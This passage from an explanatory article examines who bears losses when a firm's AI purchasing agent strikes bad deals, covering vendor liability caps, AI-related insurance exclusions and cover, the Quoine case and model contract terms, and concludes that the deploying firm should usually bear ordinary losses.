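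Suppose the wholesaler pays Pactum's 2021 licence fee of $120,000 a year and loses about $3.7 million because its agent overpays by 5% on $78 million of orders. Under such a cap, it could recover at most $120,000, or about 3% of the loss. To recover even that, it would have to prove that the vendor broke a promise. If the vendor promised only working software, an agent that bargains badly may not break that promise.

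Vendors have a reasonable argument for these caps. The customer decides whether the agent buys screws or turbines, and a vendor that earns $120,000 from a customer cannot insure all of that customer's purchases. A higher cap would raise the price for careful customers. But the cap leaves the vendor with little to lose from an error that affects one customer, and the customer often cannot examine the model or stop the vendor from changing it. The wholesaler may gain more by negotiating for notice before each update, access to the full logs and a share of any measured overpayment than by arguing at length over the cap.

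### Insurance

Insurers have started to exclude some AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. This insurance mainly covers claims by others for injury, property damage or harm from advertising. The exclusions could matter a lot to a firm whose chatbot defames a competitor, but they change little for the wholesaler, because its policy would not have covered overpriced steel even without them.

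Crime insurance may pay if a fraudster steals money, and cyber insurance may pay after an attack. Neither normally covers losses from a valid contract if the firm's own AI agent accepted bad terms while working as designed.

A few insurers sell cover for AI that performs badly. Munich Re, a German insurer, has done so since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to back a policy from the start-up Armilla for losses from faulty AI tools. These policies typically require an agreed level of performance. Suppose an insurer agrees to cover errors above a rate of 1%, and each mistake costs a tenth of the order's value. At that rate, the wholesaler would expect to lose $78,000 a year on $78 million of orders. If the true rate were 3%, the wholesaler would lose $234,000 and could claim the extra $156,000.

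The insurer will want evidence of the error rate before it sets a premium, and the wholesaler will need evidence to make a claim. A firm that has never measured its agent's errors can provide neither. Applying for insurance could therefore help even a firm that never buys it, because someone would have to find out how often the agent is wrong.

### Can firms look after themselves?

Many commercial lawyers would let the parties decide who bears the loss and who must check. The firm that runs an agent controls its instructions and limits, so it can usually prevent a mistake more cheaply than anyone else. If it could hand back every bad deal, it would have less reason to check, and its suppliers would have to check instead. Firms can also agree on their own terms, for example that either side can cancel within 24 hours. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions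 (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a template for such contracts. It is being prepared with UNCITRAL for the European Law Institute, and the May 2026 version was a working draft that the institute had not approved.

The two customers in the Quoine case show the weakness of this view. Quoine's software made the purchases for them, and Quoine's terms disclaimed responsibility for users' losses. If Quoine had let the trades stand, the customers could have owed thousands of bitcoin because of a password change they knew nothing about. A small machine shop that sells to a large manufacturer is in a similar position. It must accept the manufacturer's standard terms, and it may not know that an AI agent writes the emails it receives. The model law leaves other laws to decide whether the manufacturer must disclose this. If the agent orders ten times too many parts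 and the manufacturer refuses to pay, the shop may have a good claim but be unable to wait for the money as long as B2C2, whose final ruling took almost three years.

Large firms can also be unaware of risks, and firms can allocate only the risks they know about. A wholesaler that wrongly believes its manager reads every large order sees no need to negotiate a right to cancel or to buy insurance against the agent's errors. Quoine, by contrast, knew its system might produce absurd prices and wrote a notice about them, but failed to make the notice part of the contract.

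On balance, the firm that uses the agent should bear the loss from ordinary bad deals, because otherwise nobody has a strong reason to check them. There should be an exception, like article 8, for errors that the other side should have recognised, and firms can write one into their contracts without waiting for legislation.
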